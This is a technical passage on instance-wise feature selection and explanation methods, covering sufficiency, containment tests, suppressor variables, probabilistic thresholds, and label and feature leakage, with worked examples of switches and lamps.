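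We can try it on a selector that encodes the label in the mask. On the staircase, this selector returns $\{3\}$ (window open) when the lamp is off and $\{4\}$ (top switch down) when it is on. In the first row of the table, the window is shut and the lamp is off, so the selection is $\{3\}$. In the third row, the window is also shut but the lamp is on, so the selection is $\{4\}$, which is not contained in $\{3\}$. The selector therefore fails at the first row. It also fails at the other seven, because each position of the window and of the top switch occurs with both states of the lamp. With any data, this selector passes at an instance with label 0 only if no instance with label 1 has the same value of $X_3$, and then $X_3$ is sufficient there.

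Other codes do better, such as the earlier staircase code, which shows the window when the lamp is on and nothing when it is off. Every "off" row fails, because all rows agree on the empty set and some of them have the selection $\{3\}$. Every "on" row passes, because the rows that share its window position have either $\{3\}$ or nothing. The code therefore passes in half the rows, though it is correct in none. If the label were "on" in 90% of instances, the code would pass at least 90% of the time.

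Passing at every instance is much stronger evidence than a high pass rate. Suppose a selection passes everywhere, and $c'$ agrees with $c$ on $S(c)$. Then $S(c')$ lies inside $S(c)$, so the two instances also agree on $S(c')$, and by the test at $c'$, $S(c)$ lies inside $S(c')$. The two masks are therefore the same. The selected values alone determine the mask, so the mask can't encode any information beyond those values. If a predictor is also right on every instance that can occur, then all instances that agree with $c$ on $S(c)$ have the same masked input and hence the same label, so $S(c)$ is sufficient. Afchar and colleagues recommend checking their properties to avoid label-passing but don't explain why, and this argument gives a reason.

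But passing everywhere proves little by itself, because a method that returns all the features for every instance passes, as does one that returns none or only the window. Afchar and colleagues therefore warn against trying to maximise the pass rate.

Decision trees are a less artificial example. A tree tests one feature at a time, and people often read the features along the path to a decision as its rationale. Instances that agree on those features follow the same path, so these rationales always pass. They are also always sufficient for the tree's decision, but they can be too large. Afchar and colleagues illustrate this with three points that are equivalent to the two switches in series without the row $(0,0)$. Two trees classify all three points correctly, one testing the first switch first and the other testing the second switch first.

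| Instance | Lamp | First switch asked first | Second switch asked first | Smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | off | {1} | {1,2} | {1} |
| (1,1) | on | {1,2} | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| (1,0) | off | {1,2} | {2} | {2} |

Each tree lists an unnecessary switch for one instance, and an arbitrary choice made in building the tree determines which instance. The containment test does not detect this.

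The test also requires instances that share feature values. The features in Syn1 to Syn6 are continuous, so practically no two instances have the same value for any feature, and any method that returns at least one feature per instance passes. Afchar and colleagues suggest using the test on real data, where the correct selections are unknown. That could work for categories or counts, but for measurements with many decimals, someone would first have to decide how close two values must be to count as equal.

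### A correct selection that fails

The test assumes that the smallest sufficient subset at $c'$ lies inside $S(c)$, but the two properties imply only that $S(c)$ is sufficient at $c'$.

Ties alone can make the property fail. With the two switches in series and all four rows possible, the correct selection is $\{1\}$ at $(0,1)$ and $\{2\}$ at $(1,0)$. The row $(0,0)$ agrees with $(0,1)$ on switch 1 and with $(1,0)$ on switch 2. To satisfy the property, its selection would have to lie inside both $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, so it would have to be empty. The empty set is not sufficient, so every correct selection for this lamp violates the property somewhere.

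One might hope that the test is safe when each instance has only one smallest sufficient subset. It is not. Take a lamp with two ordinary switches, either of which can turn it on, and a master switch that cuts the power when it is up:

$$f = (x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and not } x_3.$$

Call a sufficient subset irreducible if removing any one of its features destroys its sufficiency.

| Instance $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Lamp | Irreducible sufficient subsets | Smallest |
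|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | off | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| (0,0,1) | off | {1,2}, {3} | {3} |
| (0,1,0) | on | {2,3} | {2,3} |
| (1,0,0) | on | {1,3} | {1,3} |
| (1,1,0) | on | {1,3}, {2,3} | either |
| (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) | off | {3} | {3} |

At $(0,0,0)$ the lamp is off because both ordinary switches are down, and the only smallest subset is $\{1,2\}$. At $(0,0,1)$ the master switch alone determines the lamp's state, so the smallest subset is $\{3\}$. The two instances agree on $\{1,2\}$, but $\{3\}$ is not contained in $\{1,2\}$, so the correct selection fails at $(0,0,0)$. This failure does not depend on the tie at $(1,1,0)$. Without that row, each of the other seven would have exactly one smallest subset, and the correct selection would still fail at $(0,0,0)$. This counterexample is an independent calculation and does not come from Afchar and colleagues. Anyone can repeat it by checking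 the eight rows against their definition.

The properties hold here. $\{1,2\}$ is sufficient at $(0,0,1)$, as complementary dependence requires, but it isn't the smallest sufficient subset there because an unrelated one is smaller.

This cannot happen if each instance has only one irreducible sufficient subset. If we keep removing features from $S(c)$ until any further removal would make the rest insufficient at $c'$, we are left with an irreducible sufficient subset at $c'$. The only such subset is $S(c')$, so $S(c')$ lies inside $S(c)$.

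Afchar and colleagues built tasks with this structure. Their instances are the corners of cubes, and neighbouring corners, which differ in a single feature, have opposite labels. They then delete some corners at random, so that different instances need different features. A sufficient subset for a corner must include every feature that separates it from a remaining neighbour, because without that feature the two corners would be indistinguishable. If those features are sufficient together, they form the only irreducible sufficient subset.

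Their supplement says that those features are always sufficient, which is not quite true. Suppose a corner loses its neighbours along three features, but the corner that differs from it in exactly those three features survives. Each step along an edge flips the label, so the two corners, three steps apart, have opposite labels. Yet they match on every feature that still has a surviving neighbour. This can happen only in cubes with at least three dimensions. Apart from such cases, a failure on these tasks shows a mistake, and the methods that passed more often on them also tended to select better.

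Outside such tasks, one instance often has several irreducible subsets, and the earlier lamp with 21 switches had hundreds of thousands. Researchers who work with formal logic consider these subsets worth listing. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) describes a score, due to Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, that is the proportion of an instance's irreducible subsets that contain a given feature. At $(0,0,1)$ in the example, all three features score one half. A smallest selection contains only the master switch, so readers would not learn from it that the lamp would have stayed off without that switch.

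Every correct selection passes a version of the test that compares the subsets' sizes instead of their contents. If $S(c)$ is sufficient at $c'$, the smallest sufficient subset at $c'$ cannot have more features than $S(c)$. However, the code with masks $\{3\}$ and $\{4\}$ also passes, since both have one feature. When labels are available and free of noise, it is better to check sufficiency directly, by looking for an instance that agrees with $c$ on $S(c)$ but has a different label. That check detects the code and does not depend on how many irreducible subsets there are. The containment test may still reveal unnecessary features, as when $c$ gets $\{1\}$ and an instance with the same first value gets $\{1,2\}$.

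### Averages and slopes violate the first property

The two definitions of sufficiency also differ on complementary dependence when labels are random. INVASE's target requires $p(y \mid x_I) = p(y \mid x)$ at the given instance. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the empty subset meets this target at $(0,1)$. Because all instances agree on the empty subset, complementary dependence would require it to meet the target at $(0,0)$ too, but there the average is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.1. The hierarchy also fails there, as we saw.

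The first property is in fact exactly what this definition lacks. Suppose that $I$ meets the target at $x$ and also at every $x'$ that agrees with $x$ on $I$. Because $x_I$ and $x'_I$ are the same values,

$$p(y \mid x') = p(y \mid x'_I) = p(y \mid x_I) = p(y \mid x).$$

All the completions then have the same probability, so requiring both a match and complementary dependence is the same as requiring sufficiency in the stronger sense that Afchar and colleagues define.

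Gradient-based methods have a similar gap. They measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and treat a feature with zero slope as irrelevant. For example, a heater might run at full power below 18°C, switch off above 22°C, and reduce its power steadily in between. At 10°C the slope is zero, so the method would select nothing. At 20°C the slope is not zero, so it would select temperature, even though the two instances agree on the empty subset. Afchar and colleagues show that gradients and comparisons with an average accept every sufficient subset but may also accept insufficient ones. With ideal inputs, they therefore err by selecting too few features.

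### Must a selected feature be associated with the label?

Both properties rest on the idea that a selection should contain the information that fixes the outcome. A group of researchers around Stefan Haufe in Berlin starts elsewhere. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that people who hear that a feature is "important" assume that it is related to the thing being predicted. They therefore propose the requirement

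$$X_j \text{ is important} \implies X_j \not\perp Y,$$

which says that $X_j$ and $Y$ are not statistically independent. In other words, knowing $X_j$ alone must sometimes shift the probabilities of $Y$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this the statistical association property. They regard it as necessary, though not sufficient, if explanations are to help people check models, make scientific discoveries or decide where to intervene.

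This requirement collides with functional dependence over suppressor variables, which improve predictions although they are not associated with the label. Let $z$ be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let $d$ be noise that is independent of $z$, and let

$$y = z, \qquad x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ gives $y$ exactly, although $x_2$ alone is pure noise. If $d$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, six instances can occur.

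| $y$ | $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | {1} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | {1} |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | {1,2} |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | {1,2} |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | {1} |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | {1} |

When $x_1$ is 0, either label is possible, and only $x_2$ determines which. Functional dependence selects the suppressor in these two rows and leaves it out of the other four. If $d$ has a normal distribution instead, any value of $x_1$ can occur with either label, so determining the label takes both features in every instance. The association requirement excludes $x_2$ in every instance. No selection can then satisfy both requirements, because no selection without $x_2$ is sufficient when $x_1 = 0$.

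A suppressor can improve accuracy substantially. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which both features contain correlated normal noise and only the first contains the signal. In one setting, with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best classifier is right about 87% of the time with the first feature alone and about 97% with both. The two-feature classifier gives the suppressor slightly more weight than the informative feature. SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one instance) and several other scoring methods give the suppressor a nonzero score in this model. The few that give it exactly zero all use the statistics of the training data.

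The argument for excluding suppressors is that readers may misinterpret them. Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in both sexes, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker, but a clinician who reads "marker, sex" as the reason for a diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Haufe and colleagues raise a similar worry about hiring, where a model may give weight to a protected attribute in order to remove its influence from another feature. In the example above, the output $x_1 - x_2$ is independent of $x_2$, even though the formula contains it.

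These worries concern the interpretation of a selection, and a selection that leaves out the suppressor can mislead just as badly. An example by Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, makes this easy to see, although they use it to argue the other way. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes and averages 60 units, with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have the disease. For a glucose reading of 150, these assumptions give the following probabilities:

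| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Glucose of 150 | 92% |
| Glucose of 150, breakfast of 60 units | 99.9% |
| Glucose of 150, breakfast of 110 units | 21% |

Selecting only the last patient's glucose reading would hide that breakfast explains most of it. Martin and Haufe object that Shapley values (scores that average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the others) attribute a lower probability of diabetes to a large breakfast, as if it protected against the disease. Breakfast is part of the reason for the prediction, but only because it helps interpret the glucose reading.

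Requiring association also causes problems with interactions. On the staircase, neither switch alone is associated with the lamp, so the requirement would exclude both and leave nothing to select. The same happens with $X_1$ and $X_2$ in Syn1. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues leave interactions to future work, and Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example, the product of two features that are 0 or 1, does not show this, because that product is the logical AND and each feature is associated with it. The example works if the features are −1 or 1, because the product then follows the staircase pattern.

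So association cannot be a necessary condition for every kind of importance. It is also a property of the whole dataset, so it does not reliably show which features matter for a single instance. In the café, iced coffee sales are associated with profit overall, but they may or may not matter on a particular cold day. Wilming, Budding and colleagues noticed a related effect when they tested explanation methods on small synthetic images. The two methods that best satisfied their requirement gave single images much the same explanation as the whole dataset, and these explanations bore little resemblance to the images themselves.

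The dispute affects how benchmarks should be read. In those images, one corner contained only noise, which the classifier needed in order to clean up the signal elsewhere. Anchors, a method that looks for a few features that keep the prediction nearly constant around an instance, assigned importance to that corner, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues counted this as an error. But a method that searches for sufficient subsets should often select such pixels. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, likewise report that popular methods produce many "false positives" on harder images, by which they mean features with no statistical relationship to the label. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses. For that purpose, and for any selection meant to determine the outcome, it is an error to leave out a needed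 suppressor.

Martin and Haufe use knowledge of what causes what to try to keep interactions while excluding suppressors. They assess a feature by asking what would happen if somebody set the other features' values from outside, rather than by conditioning on their observed values. Setting a patient's glucose to 150 by intervention would cut its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast would give no information about the disease and gets no credit. Setting one staircase switch by hand leaves the other in control of the lamp, so both switches get credit. This separates the two cases correctly, but it requires a causal diagram, which data alone generally cannot provide.

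## Scores and thresholds when labels are noisy

Complementary dependence and the hierarchy hold for exactly sufficient subsets, which are rare in real data. When labels are noisy, a subset can at most determine the label's probability, and it is exactly sufficient only if that probability is the same for every completion. With continuous measurements, an exactly sufficient subset usually has to include even features with a tiny effect.

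Even without noise, an exact guarantee can require a long list of features. With all 21 switches up in the earlier majority example, it takes 11 of them to guarantee that the lamp is on. But 7 make it 97% likely if each of the other 14 is equally likely to be up or down, and many readers would prefer the shorter list. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that people often criticize exact reasons as too large or uninformative.

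Afchar and colleagues therefore score each subset of features by how nearly it determines the outcome and accept the subset if its score passes a threshold. They offer one score for numerical outcomes and two for categorical ones.

### Numerical outcomes

For a numerical outcome they use the conditional variance,

$$g_I(x) = \mathrm{Var}[\,Y \mid X_I = x_I\,],$$

which measures how much the outcome still varies among instances with the same selected values. It is zero when $I$ is exactly sufficient. The relaxed definition accepts $I$ at $x$ if $g_I(x) \le \eta$, where $\eta$ is the variance one is willing to tolerate.

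In their example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and $Y = X_1 + \alpha X_2$ with $|\alpha| < 1$. Once $X_1$ is known, only $\alpha X_2$ varies. Its mean is zero, so its variance is the average of its square:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\,Y \mid X_1 = x_1\,] = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} (\alpha t)^2\, dt = \frac{\alpha^2}{3}.$$

We may therefore ignore $X_2$ when $|\alpha| \le \sqrt{3\eta}$. For $\eta = 0.01$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.1, this means $|\alpha|$ can be up to about 0.17. The threshold $\eta$ must match the units of $Y$, because changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the variance by 10,000.

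The remaining variance in this example is the same everywhere, so every instance gets the same selection. For the product $X_1X_2$, however, fixing $X_1$ at $x_1$ leaves a variance of $x_1^2/3$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the first feature is therefore enough when $|x_1|$ is at most 0.17, the second is enough when $|x_2|$ is at most 0.17, and all other instances need both. Under the exact definition, practically every instance needed both features, so the tolerance makes the selection vary between instances.

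Noise uses up the same tolerance. If $Y = X_1 + \alpha X_2 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, selecting $X_1$ leaves $\alpha^2/3 + \sigma^2$. When $\sigma^2$ alone exceeds $\eta$, even the full set of features fails. A standard identity separates the two contributions. With $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$,

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid x_I] = \mathrm{Var}[f(X) \mid x_I] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X) \mid x_I].$$

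The first term comes from the unselected features, and the second is the average noise across instances, which no selection can reduce. It would therefore make sense to apply the threshold only to the first term. That requires knowing $f$, which is easy when explaining a model but hard when explaining labels.

### Class labels

For classes, Afchar and colleagues score a subset by the probability of the most common class given the selected values:

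$$\mathrm{attr}_I(x) = \max_c P(Y = c \mid X_I = x_I), \qquad \text{accepting } I \text{ if } \mathrm{attr}_I(x) \ge 1 - \eta.$$

With $n$ classes, the score runs from $1/n$, when all are equally likely, to 1, when one is certain. Their alternative is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that takes all the classes into account:

$$\mathrm{attr}_I(x) = 1 - \frac{H_I(x)}{\ln n}, \qquad H_I(x) = -\sum_c P(Y=c \mid x_I)\ln P(Y=c \mid x_I).$$

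The class probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the entropy score drops from 0.39 for the first set to 0.14 for the second because the label is more uncertain. With only two classes, the maximum and the entropy score always rank subsets in the same order, and a cutoff of 0.75 on the maximum corresponds to 0.19 on the entropy score.

### Anchors and δ-relevant sets

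A high maximum doesn't guarantee that the likely class is the one to explain. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, avoid this problem by requiring agreement with the instance's own output. They call $S$ a δ-relevant set at $x$ if

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $z$ is a random instance, in their case a string of independent, equally likely bits. The same probability appears under the name "precision" in Anchors, as *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) points out.

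A porch lamp illustrates the difference. The lamp is on when its main switch is up and either it is dark outside or somebody has pressed an override button. Let $x_1 = 1$ mean that the main switch is up, $x_2 = 1$ that it is daylight, and $x_3 = 1$ that somebody has pressed the override. All eight combinations are equally likely. The table gives the scores at $(1,1,1)$, where the lamp is on.

| Selected features | Probability of the most common state | Probability that the lamp is on |
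|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| {1} | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| {2} | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| {3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,2} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

Daylight alone gets 0.75 from Afchar and colleagues' score because the lamp is usually off in daylight. Daylight is therefore a bad reason for the lamp being on, and its δ-relevance probability is only 0.25. δ-relevance seems the better choice for explaining a particular outcome.

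Unlike Afchar and colleagues' scores, δ-relevance does not preserve complementary dependence. Their scores depend on $x$ only through $x_I$, so instances with the same selected values get the same score, and therefore the same result at any threshold. The δ-relevance probability also depends on $f(x)$. At $(1,1,0)$ the main switch is still up but the lamp is off, so the probability for {1} is 0.25 instead of 0.75. Requiring δ-relevance at every instance with the same selected values, with δ above one half, would force all these instances to have the same output, which is exact sufficiency.

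In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) extend this definition to rules such as "FICO score at most 649", which can cover a range of values instead of fixing one. They require a precision of at least 0.95 and, among the rules that reach it, prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of instances to which the rule applies. They cannot compute the precision exactly, so they run the model on random completions until they are confident that the precision is above or below the threshold.

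The rules were tested on three kinds of model and three datasets, about income, re-arrest and bad loans. On unseen data, their average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to or above the target, but the average rule applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of instances. Rules can become very long near a decision boundary. When the model gave one person a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, the rule had nine conditions on the twelve recorded attributes. In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor were right in 93% to 100% of the cases they were willing to predict, compared with 58% to 98% after one LIME explanation.

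### Adding a feature can lower the score

The hierarchy no longer holds for single instances. In the table, the score is 0.75 for {1}, 0.5 for {1,2} and 1 for {1,2,3}. When the main switch is up, the lamp is on in three of four cases. Knowing that it is also daylight rules out the two dark cases, both with the lamp on, and leaves one case with the lamp on and one with it off. A cutoff of 0.7 therefore accepts {1} but rejects {1,2}. The conditional variance has the same problem because it rises from 3/16 for {1} to 1/4 for {1,2}.

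Averaged over the data, more features never hurt. Learning $x_2$ when the main switch is up raises the score from 0.75 to 1 in the dark and lowers it to 0.5 in daylight, so the average stays at 0.75. The general argument takes one line. If $I \subseteq J$, then $P(c \mid x_I)$ is the average of $P(c \mid X_J)$ over the instances that share $x_I$, and the maximum of averages cannot exceed the average of maxima:

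$$\max_c P(c \mid x_I) = \max_c \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid X_J) \mid x_I\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max_c P(c \mid X_J) \mid x_I\big].$$

By similar arguments, extra features cannot increase the average entropy or the average conditional variance. In the same 2026 article, Bassan and colleagues prove that extra features cannot lower the average δ-relevance probability. Averaged over the data, this probability is the expected value of $\sum_c P(c \mid X_S)^2$. For the porch lamp, the average rises from 0.8125 with {1} to 0.875 with {1,2}, although the value at $(1,1,1)$ falls.

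### Greedy searches

This affects any search that removes features one at a time. One pass through the features is enough under exact sufficiency, because a feature that we cannot remove now will not become removable later, but it may not be enough with a threshold. Suppose we start from all three features at $(1,1,1)$ and require a δ-relevance probability of at least 0.7. We first try dropping the override, but that would leave {1,2} with 0.5, so we keep it. Dropping daylight leaves {1,3} with 1, so we drop it. Dropping the main switch would then leave {3} with 0.5, so we keep it. The pass ends at {1,3}, although we could now drop the override.

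Repeating the passes solves this case but not every case. Suppose a lamp has two independent switches, each up one time in ten, and is on when they are in the same position. In an instance where both are up, the probability that the lamp is on is 82% if we know neither switch, 10% if we know one, and 100% if we know both. With δ = 0.8, we cannot remove either switch alone, so the search returns both, even though the empty set would pass. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses the term "locally minimal" for sets from which no single feature can be removed, and notes that such a set may still contain a smaller one that passes.

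If the average over the data must reach δ, removing more features can never bring the average back up once it falls short. Bassan and colleagues prove that greedy deletion then always ends at a subset with no smaller passing subset inside it. On a finite dataset, greedy deletion takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. For a neural network's prediction on one instance, no polynomial-time method can guarantee such a subset unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that the difficulty extends to decision trees, even though the exact version (δ = 1) has a simple, fast algorithm for them, so allowing a few exceptions can make the search harder.

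Finding a set close to the smallest size is also hard. Returning all $d$ features gives a set at most $d$ times the smallest size. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor of $d^{0.99}$ for every Boolean function. This remains true if the algorithm may accept probabilities slightly below δ.

Anchors starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. A purely greedy version cannot undo a bad early choice, so Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best candidates at each step. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) instead restores monotonicity by replacing the conditional probability in the definition with a joint probability. For example, one could limit the share of all instances that match $x$ on $S$ and have a different output, which adding features can never increase. But if the features are independent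 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, fewer than one in a thousand instances match $x$ on any given ten of them, so a long selection could pass simply because almost no instances match it.

A threshold on the average has a disadvantage too. The exact global answer is unique on a complete domain, but Bassan and colleagues show that a threshold below 1 can allow exponentially many minimal answers. For the lamp with 21 switches, all sets of the same size have the same average, so if 11 switches meet the threshold and 10 do not, each of the 352,716 sets of 11 is a minimal answer.

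### Choosing the threshold

The average of Afchar and colleagues' class score is the best accuracy that any predictor can reach from the features in $I$, so one can choose a threshold for a global selection by deciding how much accuracy to give up. The score at a single instance has no such guarantee, because another feature may reverse the prediction.

A useful cutoff must lie above the score of the empty set and no higher than the score of the full set. If 90% of all labels are "yes", the empty set already scores 0.9 everywhere. If somebody records the staircase lamp wrongly one time in ten, even the full set scores only 0.9. In 22% of Syn1 instances, the label probability is within 0.025 of one half, so the full set cannot score above 0.525, even though two features completely determine that probability. A single cutoff for the whole dataset is therefore often too low for some instances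 and too high for others. Where the probabilities are known, a better criterion limits how much they vary between completions, using the first term of the variance identity.

Raising the cutoff never makes the smallest passing subset smaller, but it can change which features that subset contains. At $(1,1,1)$ on the porch, a cutoff of 0.7 on the most common state allows {2}, while 0.9 requires {1,3}. A selection is therefore worth checking at more than one cutoff to see how much it changes.

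Afchar and colleagues chose their cutoffs using 100 extra synthetic tasks with known answers. The best cutoff for the class-probability score was 0.75 or 0.76, depending on how large a subset the method considered. (In this part of the article, η stands for the cutoff instead of the tolerance.) For methods that score features separately, they kept every feature that scored above a fixed fraction of the highest score at that instance. The best fraction ranged from 0.18 for a simple additive model to 0.82 for L2X.

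These fractions may not suit other data. At $(1,1,1)$ on the porch, the Shapley values are 0.42 for the main switch, −0.08 for daylight and 0.29 for the override. The best fraction for Shapley values in those tasks was 0.73, which puts the cutoff here at 0.30. The override's value is just below that, so the selection is {1}, whereas the smallest sufficient subset is {1,3}. On real data, the correct selection is usually unknown, so it can't be used to adjust the fraction.

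Maximizing the score avoids a cutoff, but *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) warns that this adds features for tiny gains. The paper proposes maximizing sufficiency under a limit on complexity, so the user has to choose that limit instead of a cutoff.

### Why slopes and baselines are only proxies

Many methods avoid scoring subsets altogether. They measure the slope of the output at $x$, or compare the output with a baseline such as an average. Afchar and colleagues relate both to exact sufficiency through the set $B_I$, which contains the instances where changing only the features in $I$ can change the output. Write $\bar I$ for the features outside $I$, and a long bar over a set of instances for all the instances outside it. An instance is outside $B_I$ exactly when the features in $\bar I$ are sufficient there, so

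$$B_I = \overline{A_{\bar I}}.$$

Let $G_I$ contain the instances where the derivative of $f$ with respect to the features in $I$ is not zero. Let $C_I$ contain those where the output differs from its average when the features in $I$ vary and the others stay fixed:

$$C_I = \{x : f(x) \ne \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{\bar I} = x_{\bar I}]\}.$$

The article's printed formula fixes $X_I$ instead, which would make the results below false. For example, if $f(x) = x_1$, then $\{1\}$ is sufficient everywhere, but the average given only $X_2$ generally differs from $x_1$.

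A nonzero derivative means that moving the features in $I$ changes the output. If the output differs from an average over completions, at least one completion must have a different output. Both $G_I$ and $C_I$ therefore lie inside $B_I$. Putting $\bar I$ in place of $I$ gives $C_{\bar I} \subseteq \overline{A_I}$ and $G_{\bar I} \subseteq \overline{A_I}$, and taking complements gives

$$A_I \subseteq \overline{C_{\bar I}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_I \subseteq \overline{G_{\bar I}}.$$

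In words, if $I$ is sufficient at $x$, neither test detects an effect of the remaining features. The converse fails for both tests.

The slope test misses any change that begins further away from the instance, as with the earlier heater at 10°C. A decision tree has zero slope at almost every instance. For several features at once, $G_I$ uses the mixed derivative, which is also zero for $x_1 + x_2$ even though both features matter. For a single feature and a smooth function, averaging the squared slope over the data solves this problem, because a function that changes anywhere must have a nonzero slope somewhere. Afchar and colleagues accept this kind of average for global selection but object to dropping the average when selecting features for single instances.

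The baseline test fails when the output equals the average by coincidence. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, use a score that detects such cases. They keep the features in $S$, draw the others at random, and measure the expected squared change in the output. With $z$ for the randomly completed instance,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(f(x) - f(z)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]\big)^2 + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}[f(z)].$$

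The first term is the gap that baseline methods measure. The second is half the conditional variance of the output, if the random draws follow the distribution given the selected values. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, selecting nothing at $(0,1)$ leaves no gap but a variance of 0.08, so the score correctly shows that the selection is incomplete. For outputs that are always 0 or 1, the score is half the probability that the output changes, so setting an upper limit on the score is the same as requiring δ-relevance.

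Adding up contributions does not solve the problem either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are "complete" (the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output) and "linear" (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores). It proves that such methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, even for moderately rich classes of model. It also finds that once the question is concrete, running the model many times can work better than many complex attribution methods. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that the Shapley values used in SHAP lack rigor and can mislead people, and surveys scores based on formal logic as a replacement.

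## When the choice of features itself carries information

A score such as the probability of the most common class depends only on the selected values, not on how the selector chose them, and the codes described earlier work through that choice. Oosterhuis and colleagues state two conditions under which a selector's choices carry no information themselves, and they prove what a selector must do to meet them. The conditions exclude all the codes, but also some selections that seem entirely correct.

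### Label leakage and feature leakage

Someone who receives the values $x_S$ from a selector learns those values, and also learns that the selector chose to show $S$. With $M$ for the mask, a selector has no label leakage if the choice adds nothing about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S, M = S) \quad \text{for every selection that can occur.}$$

It has no feature leakage if the choice adds nothing about the values it hides:

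$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S, M = S).$$

The staircase selector that shows the window when the lamp is on, and nothing when it is off, leaks the label completely. Given only the window's position, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, but seeing the window at all reveals that the lamp is on.

A selector can also leak features without leaking the label. Suppose it returns $\{X_1, X_2\}$ when the window is open and $\{X_1, X_4\}$ when it is shut. Either pair determines the lamp in every row, so the choice between them adds no information about the lamp, but it does reveal whether the window is open.

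If a selector computes its mask from the features alone, the mask can carry information about the label only by carrying information about the hidden features. A selector that does not leak hidden features therefore cannot leak the label.

### What a leak-free selector must do

Bayes' rule shows how the choice of $S$ changes the odds of the hidden values:

$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S, M = S) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)\,\frac{P(M = S \mid x)}{P(M = S \mid x_S)}.$$

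The odds stay the same only if the fraction equals 1, which means that the probability of choosing $S$ is the same whatever the hidden values are. This gives the theorem of Oosterhuis and colleagues: a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each mask depends only on the values that this mask selects. In symbols,

$$x_S = x'_S \implies P(M = S \mid x) = P(M = S \mid x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ that can occur.}$$

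A selector leaks if even one pair of instances breaks this rule. The café selector that leaves out the temperature on warm days breaks it, because the omitted temperature determines which list the selector returns.

If the selector is deterministic, the rule requires that all instances which agree with $x$ on the features selected for $x$ get the same mask. The containment test of Afchar and colleagues, when passed at every instance, requires exactly this. Decision trees therefore leak nothing when the features along the path are taken as the rationale.

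A constant mask never leaks either, however useless it is, so freedom from leakage can only ever be one requirement among several.

### Revealing features one step at a time

The theorem does not say how to build a selector. A neural network that reads the whole instance and scores every possible mask will normally break the rule, because even the step that makes the probabilities add up to 1 uses the hidden values. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which works as follows:

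1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. From the values revealed so far, compute a probability of stopping, and stop with that probability.
3. Otherwise use the same revealed values to compute probabilities for what to reveal next, draw one or more features, and reveal them.
4. Repeat until the process stops or reaches a fixed number of steps. The revealed features are the selection, and the predictor uses them alone.

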